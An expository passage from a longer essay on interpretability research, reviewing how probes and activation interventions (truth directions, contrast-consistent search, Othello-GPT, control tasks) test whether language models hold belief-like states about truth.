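In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) produced readable text with a known hidden cause. He had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while he steered it, at every token, along one of eight directions that formed a ring in activation space. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to a neighbouring one. He then trained a much smaller student model from scratch on the text alone.

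An ideal observer, who knows the rules of the ring and how each direction changes the writer's word probabilities, can identify the current direction 76.2 percent of the time. A probe on the student's activations identified it 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing, and matched the observer's full posterior with an R² of 0.49. Jerpelea also trained a second student on text in which the steering could jump from any direction to any other. When tested on the documents from the ring, this student reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the first student's success therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the wording, and only a little from having learned the ring. Before the first switch in each document, when knowing the ring doesn't help, the two students did equally well. Jerpelea did not alter the posterior in the student's activations to test whether its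 predictions would change accordingly.

Such states are harder to find when a model reads natural text, whose hidden causes nobody designed. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pre-trained model for groups of features arranged like the triangle of Mess3. Only one group was supported by both prediction and intervention, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

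### Is a posterior over sources a belief?

These posteriors have much in common with credences. They come in degrees, change with the evidence, and can be wrong. If source B happens to write "rain, rain", the posterior on A rises to 0.94 even though B is the writer. In the experiments by Ehrlich and colleagues and by Balcells and colleagues, the posteriors also affect predictions roughly as their content would lead one to expect. BigVAE's guidance vector has fewer of these features, since it stays the same however the text continues.

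A posterior over sources can be about the world, because sources are part of the world. Someone who hears a voice through a wall and thinks it is the radio has an ordinary belief about a source. Similarly, if a language model has a state that represents its current text as written by a child, and it uses that state to predict spelling mistakes, the state is correct only if a child wrote the text.

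But a belief about who is speaking is different from a belief about what they say. Suppose two reporters each write one word a day. The first lives where it rains on 80 percent of days and always tells the truth. The second lives where it rains on 20 percent of days and always writes the opposite of the truth. Both write "rain" 80 percent of the time, so they can't be told apart by their reports, and a model predicts just as well if it treats both as a single source, A. If the two reporters are equally likely, a new report of "rain" means there is a 50 percent chance that it rained where the reporter lives. So even if the model is almost certain that source A is writing, that certainty is not a credence that it rained.

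Real training data is richer than this. It may include a neighbour's complaint about puddles or a cancelled cricket match as well as the reporter's word, and a model that has to predict all of them may do better if it represents the weather itself. In some texts, the hidden cause is a state of affairs that the text is about. Shai and colleagues note that in a written record of a chess game, the position on the board determines which moves can follow, so the belief state corresponds to the position. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) extends this research to games with hidden information. In a card game, for example, a posterior over an opponent's hand would concern both the cause of the opponent's moves and a fact about the game.

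Next-token prediction can lead a model to represent the world, but only to the extent that the world affects the text. The experiments with letters, numbers and planted variables can't show how much this applies to ordinary claims. The letters F and Q aren't claims. Jerpelea's documents do contain statements, but he probed for the direction of the steering, which is unrelated to whether the statements are true.

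Someone could dispute even the claim that these states are about a source, and say that the activations are only about future tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many HMMs can generate the same sequences. A perfect predictor only has to distinguish histories that lead to different futures, and a researcher then describes the resulting states in terms of one particular HMM. Shai and colleagues expect networks to settle on the minimal description of the process, which narrows the options, but that description need not match whatever produced the text.

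It is also unclear how widely a model can use such a posterior. In human vision, for comparison, a shaded disc looks like a bump or a dent partly because the visual system treats light as coming from above, yet most people have never formed an opinion about where the light in a picture comes from. The posterior over a letter generator's hidden states may be similarly limited. It affects the model's prediction of the next letter, but Balcells and colleagues did not test whether the model can report it or use it in other tasks.

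The strongest of these results support calling the posterior a credence-like state about the process that produced the text, but not about whether the text's claims are true. For example, a model that has read twenty wrong answers by a confused geography student may correctly identify the source of the text and therefore expect "Paris is in" to continue with "Spain". To predict the student well, the model might need one state that represents the student's tendency to make mistakes and another that represents where Paris is, and only the second could be a belief that Paris is in France.

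## What a probe shows about information on truth

Since 2022, researchers have trained probes on the activations that true and false sentences produce, looking for states that track whether a sentence is true regardless of who is writing it. The probes often classify new sentences correctly. But the true sentences in a dataset usually share other features too, and a probe can succeed by detecting any of those instead.

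### How a linear probe works

Training a probe usually requires sentences that someone has already labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 such sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made a true sentence from one row of a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and a false one by using a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34").

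The researcher runs each sentence through the model and records h, which here is the activation at a chosen layer and the last token. Only the last position can reflect the whole sentence, so it is the natural place to look for a verdict on it. The simplest kind of probe is linear and computes

p(true) = sigmoid(w · h)

The vector w has one weight for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), then turns this total, x, into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers and w were (2, −1). A sentence with h = (1.5, 1) would have a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and one with h = (−0.5, 1) would have a total of −2 and a probability of 0.12.

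Training adjusts w but doesn't change the language model. The penalty for a sentence is −log₂ p if it is true and −log₂(1 − p) if it is false, so a probability of 0.88 gives a penalty of 0.18 bits for a true sentence and 3.07 bits for a false one. If training succeeds, w is a truth direction, and the activations of true sentences tend to lie further along it than those of false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training sentences by coincidence.

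### From a successful probe to information

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding gives three criteria for saying that a set of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information for its task, and an activation must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe alone tests only the first criterion. Harding defines activations as carrying information about a property if and only if someone can find a probe for it whose average penalty on unseen inputs is below some threshold.

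The average penalty matters because it puts a lower limit on the mutual information, which is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

I(truth; h) = H(truth) − H(truth | h) ≥ H(truth) − average penalty

H(truth) is the uncertainty about whether a sentence is true before anyone looks at the activation h, which is 1 bit if half the sentences are true. H(truth | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and no probe can have an expected penalty below it. In this case, if a probe has an average penalty of 0.4 bits, the activation carries at least 0.6 bits of information about truth. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an average penalty of 1 bit, so the lower bound it gives is zero.

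Most experiments instead report accuracy, the share of sentences that the probe puts on the correct side of 0.5. If a probe gets 80 percent of sentences right, a researcher can assign a probability of 0.8 to each verdict, for an average log loss of 0.72 bits. So an accuracy of 80 percent guarantees at least 0.28 bits of information. An accuracy of 20 percent guarantees just as much, because the researcher can reverse every verdict.

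Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement is more demanding: verdicts must be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. They argue that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Researchers can therefore test only claims with settled answers. This excludes claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people would like to know whether a model believes them.

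### Testing on a topic left out of training

Azaria and Mitchell expected to find information about truth because it helps predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text may well go on to call this an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to other planets.

Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so a probe couldn't succeed on chemical elements by memorising which cities are in which countries. Each probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. On the open model OPT-6.7b, probes on the best of the five layers tested averaged 71 percent accuracy, ranging from 61 percent for animals to 81 percent for cities and companies. On the other model they tested, the average reached 83 percent.

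The same kind of probe reached only 54 percent on activations from BERT, an older language model, so not every numerical encoding of a sentence makes its truth easy to read. OPT-6.7b also reached only about 54 percent when the researchers showed it a few labelled examples and asked it to label the sentences. The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use in its answers, but a small model may also be bad at following the format of such a prompt.

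The model was reading sentences that other people had supplied, not asserting them, so a good score on this test doesn't amount to detecting lies, despite the paper's title.

### Training a probe without labels

A few months earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had published a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were concerned about questions that people can't answer reliably and so can't label correctly. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

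For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and another that answers "No" (x⁻), and records an activation for each. Since the two texts end in different words, a probe could tell them apart without any information about cats. To prevent this, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". The probe is linear, and training minimises

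[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. If the probe gives both answers 0.9, the two terms are 0.64 and 0.81. If it gives both answers 0.5, the first term is zero, and only the second term, which is 0.25, discourages this way out.

As a side effect, the second term also pushes the probe's outputs toward 0 and 1 during training, however uncertain the model may be, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16 to the loss, while 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.0001. The outputs therefore can't be read as the model's credences.

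The formula also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so no CCS probe can score below 50 percent. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2 percent accurate after correcting for their bias toward one of the two options, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7 percent accurate.

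In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations apparently still carried information about the right answers when the model was giving wrong ones. Most of the other models weren't misled by the prompt, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

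### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

A detector might check only whether the city and the country in a sentence go together. It would classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Spain" as false, so it would score 100 percent on affirmative sentences like these. Because it ignores the word "not", it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Spain" as false. It would score 0 percent on negated sentences and 50 percent on an even mix of the two. Nobody could distinguish it from a detector of truth using a dataset without negations.

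Azaria and Mitchell used sentences with few or no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore trained the same kind of probe on LLaMA 30b, another open model, and tested it on negated versions of sentences about scientific facts and companies. The table shows the percentage of sentences classified correctly, as a range over three layers.

| Test sentences and training | Scientific facts | Companies |
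|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, with the topic left out of training | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated, after training on other topics without negations | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Negated, after training on all affirmative sentences and on negated ones from the other topic | 53–60 | 57–63 |

On scientific facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to roughly 40 to 60 percent when the sentences were negated, depending on the layer and the training. A probe with 82 percent accuracy that ignored "not" altogether, like the imaginary detector, should get about 18 percent of the negated sentences right. These probes got about twice as many right, so "not" had some effect on their outputs, but much less than it has on whether a sentence is true.

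The last row is harder to interpret because those probes had been trained on the labelled affirmative version of every test sentence. A probe might classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true because it had partly memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true.

These failures don't show that the information is missing, because on Harding's definition one successful probe is enough to establish that it is there, whatever other probes fail to find. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann agree that more negated examples would probably produce better probes. Marks and Tegmark later looked for truth directions that hold across logical combinations of sentences. Missing negations are easy to notice and add, but it is harder to build a dataset in which truth doesn't coincide with, for example,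 being widely believed.

The results do limit what the original success established. Harding's definition is relative to a set of inputs, and so is a probe's success. A probe trained and tested on affirmative sentences shows only that the activations carry information about which affirmative sentences are true. Testing it on a topic left out of training extends the result to new subjects but not to new sentence forms.

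This limitation still matters because researchers continue to use the method. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested it on altered versions of statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure a model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions. It pairs each question with each of the four answers and selects the answer whose pair the probe scores highest. If such a probe ignored "not", it would select a wrong answer to a question like "Which of these cities is not in France?"

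### Why consistency does not single out truth

Negation should be less of a problem for CCS, which trains on statements together with their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on LLaMA 30b with pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Training brought the loss close to zero, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. At two of the three layers they report, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average probability of at least 0.97 and sentences with "not" at most 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", although CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this. Part of the reason may be that these probes had a hidden layer, because the subtraction guarantees the two groups equal average scores before the sigmoid only if the probe is linear.

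Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the difficulty is more general. Take any yes-or-no feature f of the questions, for example whether a question has an even number of letters. Suppose that for each question q the probe outputs p(x⁺) = f(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q). When the number of letters is even, f(q) is 1 and the loss is

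[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0

When the number is odd, f(q) is 0 and the loss is

[0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0

So the probe achieves the lowest possible loss even though its answer to "Are cats mammals?" depends only on the number of letters in the question. Sorting the questions by their true answers satisfies the consistency condition, but so does every other way of sorting them into two groups.

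Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the feature from activations. The number of letters in a question, for example, may be very hard to read from activations, so they ran experiments with features that might be easier to read.

In one experiment, researchers gave DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. Many of the probes instead identified the random word in every case, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

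In a more natural version, the prompt described a reviewer called Alice and gave her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The probes then mostly recovered Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only be detecting whether two words match, rather than a representation of what Alice believes. Each prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe that detects whether this last word matches the one in Alice's opinion would give the same results.

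The activations still contained information about the reviews' sentiment. In the researchers' plots, the reviews still formed groups by sentiment, though less prominently than by the added word or opinion, and a probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments. Without labels, training tends to find the most prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS often agreed with a method that has no consistency condition and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The consistency condition may therefore have contributed little to the results of Burns and colleagues.

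*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove prominent distractions by clustering the activations before normalising them. This could remove distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed", but the most prominent remaining feature might still not be knowledge.

### Random labels as a control

A probe can also succeed by computing whether a sentence is true when the language model hasn't. Activations preserve most of the input, so a probe as powerful as a second language model could reconstruct "Paris is in Spain" from them and then classify it as false using geographical information from its own training. Measuring the mutual information between activations and truth doesn't rule this out, because the words of such a sentence determine whether it is true, and any activation from which the words can be recovered therefore carries full information about its truth. A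 successful probe is interesting because it can extract that information with a simple computation.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on random labels to find out how much a probe can learn on its own. They used ELMo, an older language model. In the real task, the probe had to identify each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label.

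A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The second probe was hardly better at grammar but far better at memorising, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal the problem, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

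A similar control for truth could give each pairing of a city and a country a random label and test how well the probe learns the labels. Azaria and Mitchell's probe has three hidden layers, so it might learn them well. Their held-out topics offer some protection, because memorised labels for cities don't help with chemical elements. But neither safeguard would identify the detector that ignores "not". That detector follows a general rule, so it would fail on random labels, as a good probe should. If it also checked whether an element is paired with the correct atomic number, it would pass the test on a new topic.

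Harding sees a further purpose in such controls. Researchers use a probe as a stand-in for the network's later layers because they don't know how those layers read the activation. The later layers presumably don't work by memorising arbitrary labels, so a probe that does is a poor stand-in.

### Information that the model never uses

A language model may not use information that a linear probe can read from its activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and the second encodes the topic. A probe with weights w = (5, 0) classifies every sentence correctly. If the later layers give the first number a weight of zero, changing it from 1 to −1 would not affect what the model writes. The probe's accuracy would be the same whether that weight was zero or large. A network might compute such an unused number as a by-product of something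 it does use, such as how often two names occur together.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a person who forecasts stock prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. If the uncle expects a price to rise, the forecaster predicts that it will fall. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them, and he follows his own predictions when he buys stocks. Similarly, training penalises the probe, but never the language model, for inaccurate probabilities. A probe output of 0.88 is an estimate based on the model's activation, and the model need not have a credence of 0.88 in anything.

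If a simple probe classifies new sentences about cities correctly but does badly on random labels, the activations carry easily readable information about which of those sentences are true. The probe's success doesn't show whether the state it reads is about truth or about which names tend to appear together. It also doesn't show whether the model uses that state when it writes, which researchers can test by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes.

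## What interventions show about causal use

An intervention changes an activation while the model runs. If a probe has found a truth direction and the later layers use it, moving an activation along that direction should change the output. How the output changes may show what the later layers use the direction for.

### Removing, adding and reversing a direction

Let d be a vector of length 1 along the truth direction. The product h · d then measures how far the activation h lies along it. Researchers commonly make one of three edits:

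- Removing the direction: h′ = h − (h · d) d
- Adding to it: h′ = h + α d
- Reversing it: h′ = h − 2 (h · d) d

The number α sets the size of the push, and a negative α pushes toward "false". Suppose an activation is h = (3, 1), the truth direction is d = (1, 0), and the later layers compute the log-odds of answering "True" as 2h₁ + 0.5h₂. The sigmoid function turns these log-odds into a probability.

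| Edit | Activation | Log-odds | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 6.5 | 0.998 |
| Adding with α = −2 | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Removing | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Reversing | (−3, 1) | −5.5 | 0.004 |

Removing the direction doesn't bring the probability down to 0.5, because the second number still slightly favours "True".

### A criterion for use

According to Harding, a system uses the information an activation carries about a property if and only if reducing that information, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, makes the system perform worse at some task, such as labelling sentences.

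Here too, Harding lets probes stand in for the later layers, and admits only probes that are plausible models of what those layers could compute. An edit that turns h into h′ must satisfy two conditions. For every such probe g that successfully reads the property,

H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

where H is the uncertainty of the probe's output. And for every such probe k that reads some other property,

KL(k(h) ‖ k(h′)) ≈ 0

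which means that the probe's probabilities stay nearly the same.

In the toy case, a probe that outputs sigmoid(2h₁) starts at 0.998, with an uncertainty of about 0.025 bits. Removing the direction moves the output to 0.5, with an uncertainty of 1 bit, so the edit meets the first condition. Reversing the direction moves the output to 0.002, which has the same uncertainty as 0.998, so a reversal doesn't reduce the information in Harding's sense. She classes it as a different kind of edit, which pushes the probes toward a chosen answer.

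The first condition covers every plausible probe because a model may store the same information twice. Suppose the activation has a third number, h₃, that copies h₁, and the log-odds of "True" are h₁ + h₃ + 0.5h₂. Removing only h₁ lowers the probability of "True" from 0.998 to 0.97, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses information about truth.

The second condition guards against the opposite mistake. In Harding's example, the language model BERT fills in the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us", and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher then erases the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT gives the two verbs equal probability. But if the edit also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, that damage could explain the result just as well.

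No experiment can check every probe and every property, so Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample. The second condition is especially hard to meet for truth. In a dataset where all the true sentences are also widely believed, a probe for truth and a probe for being widely believed are the same probe, so no edit can make one uncertain without affecting the other.

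### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Board games make it easier to know what an edit should do. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. When the researchers removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was only 0.02 percent, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

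Probes with a hidden layer could read the contents of each square from the activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. To edit a square, Li and colleagues repeatedly nudged the activation x in the direction that most reduced the mismatch L between the probe's reading and the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

After an edit to one layer, the next layer partly restored the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit in every later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another thousand boards, which no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

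Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white had failed on this network, with error rates above 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the code for a black disc switches with every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 99.6 percent accurate. The researchers could then change a disc's colour by adding a single vector to each layer's activation, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit, while erasing a disc left an average of 0.02.

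These edits are good evidence of use because the network outputs moves, not the state of the edited square. To output legal moves after an edit, it has to combine the edited square with its neighbours according to the rules of the game. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, there is nothing left to trap in that row, so the move becomes illegal unless it traps a disc in another direction.

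However, the network can also predict moves without relying on the complete board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough once few squares are empty. Edits to the board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so a network can evidently use a state without depending on it alone.

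Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the findings about information to larger models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Shifting sentences along a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) edited LLaMA-2 models as they processed ordinary sentences. They wrote sets of simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, then added negations and statements joined with "and" or "or". For comparison, they made a set of texts that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one.

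To find out where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a few labelled statements, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, this made "TRUE" more likely when the activation came from the city's name, from the last word and full stop of the statement, or from the end of the prompt, where the activation already encoded the word "true". They concentrated on the last word and full stop of the statement, where an activation could summarise the whole sentence.

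They calculated a truth direction, which they call the mass-mean direction, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

θ is the difference between the two groups' averages, so if the averages were (2, 1) and (−1, 0), θ would be (3, 1). An ordinary linear probe often finds a different direction, because training tilts it away from other features that overlap with truth. The tilt helps the probe separate the two groups but can also turn it away from the direction along which the model encodes truth.

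In the main experiment, the model saw two labelled translations, such as the false claim that "fruta" means "goat", and then a new one to label. The researchers added θ to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect of the edit on false statements is

(PD after the edit − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

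Suppose PD is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the edit raises it to 0.56 for the false ones. The effect is then 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The table shows some results for the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
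|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities changed how the models labelled Spanish translations, so its effect isn't specific to geography. The three kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the smaller model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which direction a model uses.

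Some of the mass-mean direction's advantage may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift to move the probe's score from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. The mass-mean shift is the whole difference between the average activations for true and false statements, while any other linear probe's shift is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction. If the averages differ by (2, 2) and a probe's direction is (1, 0), the mass-mean shift has a length of 2.83 and the probe's shift has a length of 2.

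### Strengthening one of two answers

Yalon and colleagues have a weak criterion that counts the representations of both Paris and New York as beliefs. They edited two newer models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, and let the models write out their reasoning before answering.

To measure how strongly a candidate answer is present, researchers copy an activation into a separate run of the same model, where it replaces the "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Paris, the activation counts as encoding Paris. The dominance of Paris is the share of activations, across layers and positions, that pass this test. If 6 of 12 activations yield Paris and 3 yield New York, Paris has a dominance of 0.5 and New York has 0.25, so Paris leads by 0.25.

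The measure responds more strongly when a prompt asserts an answer than when it only mentions it. On plain factual questions, the correct answer had a median lead of 0.45 in Gemma. The lead fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer in a neutral sentence, such as "New York is a city". When the prompt asserted the wrong answer, the lead fell to −0.35, which put the wrong answer ahead. Wrong answers also gained more when they were credited to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous Reddit post, just as ordinary beliefs respond to the reliability of a source.

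For the intervention, Yalon and colleagues took an activation h′ that encoded the answer the model had not chosen. They added it at regular intervals while the model wrote its reasoning:

h ← (h + α h′) · |h| / |h + α h′|

The fraction restores the original length of h, much as BigVAE's sampler does for its mixtures. The intervention stopped before the final answer, so its effect had to reach the answer through the reasoning or through activations at earlier positions.

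For the success rates of 66.7 to 85.4 percent, an edit counted as a success if it shifted the gap between the two answers' scores in the intended direction, even if the model still gave the same answer. An edit with random effects would succeed about half the time. The rates are clearly higher than that, but they don't measure how often the answer changed.

It is also unclear whether the edit strengthened a belief or only made a topic more prominent. Adding an activation that encodes New York could make the model write more about New York in its reasoning, which could make New York a more likely answer even if the model did not come to represent it as the capital of France.

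### Unrelated directions and abnormal activations

The last row of Marks and Tegmark's results shows why edits need careful interpretation. The direction in that row comes from text that makes no factual claims, and a probe trained on that text is bad at telling true statements from false ones. Yet on the 13-billion-parameter model, editing along it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, compared with 0.85 for the best truth direction. On both models, the truth direction's advantage is small for false statements and much larger for true ones.

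The researchers suggest that a model could label the translation sentences partly by how probable they are as text, since the true ones are also much more probable (a correlation of 0.95). A push toward "probable" would then also be a push toward "TRUE". But they still list the strength of the effect as an open question. Negated translations could help to settle it, because the true ones are mostly less probable (a correlation of −0.89), so a model that labels them correctly can't be relying on probability. If a push toward "probable" still made the model answer "TRUE", the direction would have to work in some other way.

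A random vector of the same length would also be a useful control. A large enough change in almost any direction will disturb the later layers, and if the only possible answers are "TRUE" and "FALSE", any disturbance that affects the answer has to favour one of them.

The risk is greater when an edit moves an activation outside its normal range. Suppose the values of h · d run from 2 for clearly false sentences to 6 for clearly true ones, with an average of 4. Removing the direction sets the value to 0, and reversing it turns 6 into −6. No real sentence produces either value, and training never prepared the later layers for them. It is safer to move the value to the average or to reflect it around the average, which turns 6 into 2:

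h′ = h − 2 (h · d − 4) d

Yalon and colleagues restore the activation's length, which prevents only one kind of abnormality. A vector of normal length can still point in a direction that no text produces. For instance, when Sarfati and colleagues moved Llama's activations in a straight line between two normal ones, the mean of the predicted numbers was correct but the spread was far too wide.

The best way to avoid mistaking a malfunction for causal use is to predict an effect that a malfunction is unlikely to produce. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal state to represent boards that no legal game can reach, which put the network in an unfamiliar situation. But a network that had merely broken down would be very unlikely to pick almost exactly the moves that the rules allow on those boards, as Othello-GPT did.

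### Changed verdicts and changed beliefs

Suppose an edit reliably changed a model's output from "TRUE" to "FALSE" without side effects. The model would be using the edited state, but that state might represent only which word to write. In the toy case, the log-odds are 2h₁ + 0.5h₂ whether h₁ represents the truth of the sentence or a plan to write "True".

Marks and Tegmark's experiment gives some evidence against the second reading. They learned their directions from bare statements, with no request for a label, and they edited the model's internal state at the end of the statement instead of the end of the prompt, where the state already reflects the model's answer. But two labelled examples came before each edited statement, so the model could already have been preparing to write a label when it reached the full stop.

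How someone uses a belief depends on what they want. An honest speaker and a deceiver both do better with true beliefs, but they use them to say different things. Knowing how an edit changes a model's belief is therefore not enough to predict what the model should say. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that grammar doesn't have this problem. If an edit changes the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are".

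Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for effects on what the model advises. In their example, a user is about to go out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model should recommend the umbrella. If someone pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, a model that uses this state as a belief should recommend the newspaper, which gives at least some temporary protection. In a second example, a similar edit to the claim that 75 is bigger than 50 should make the model recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one to a user who wants to save money. Both examples illustrate what to test and are not experimental results.

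The apple helps distinguish general damage to the model from a specific change in what it represents. A model damaged by an edit might recommend anything, but one that had only stopped representing umbrellas as useful should still prefer a newspaper to an apple.

The test would be stronger if it also varied the user's goal, because an edit that merely suppressed the word "umbrella" would lead the model to recommend the newspaper too. If the user wants to get soaked, an unedited model should advise against the umbrella because it would keep the user dry. That objection no longer applies if the edit has made the model treat umbrellas as useless against rain, so the model should become more likely to recommend the umbrella. Suppressing the word would make that recommendation less likely whatever the user wanted.

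Marks and Tegmark's interventions test only the model's verdicts, because all it does is label the edited statement. Yalon and colleagues test something close to a verdict, the model's answer to a question about the edited fact. They didn't test whether a model with a stronger representation of New York would also, for example, tell a traveller to go there to see the French parliament.

In another of their experiments, an injected state affected a task other than naming the answer. The researchers labelled 30 questions from 1 to 3 according to how dominant a certain answer was in Gemma's activations, then showed them to Gemma without explaining the labels. Gemma then labelled new factual questions correctly 42 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. When the researchers injected the wrong answer's activation, the share of questions that Gemma labelled as high for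 that answer rose from 17 to 47 percent. But the labels reflect only how prominent an answer is, not whether the model treats it as correct.

The Othello experiments come closest to testing downstream effects, since a change to one square affects the legality of moves elsewhere. Ehrlich and colleagues' edits to posteriors are similar in this respect, because they changed predictions as Bayes' rule requires. But these networks only predict the next symbol, so nobody can give them a different goal to see whether they use the same state differently.

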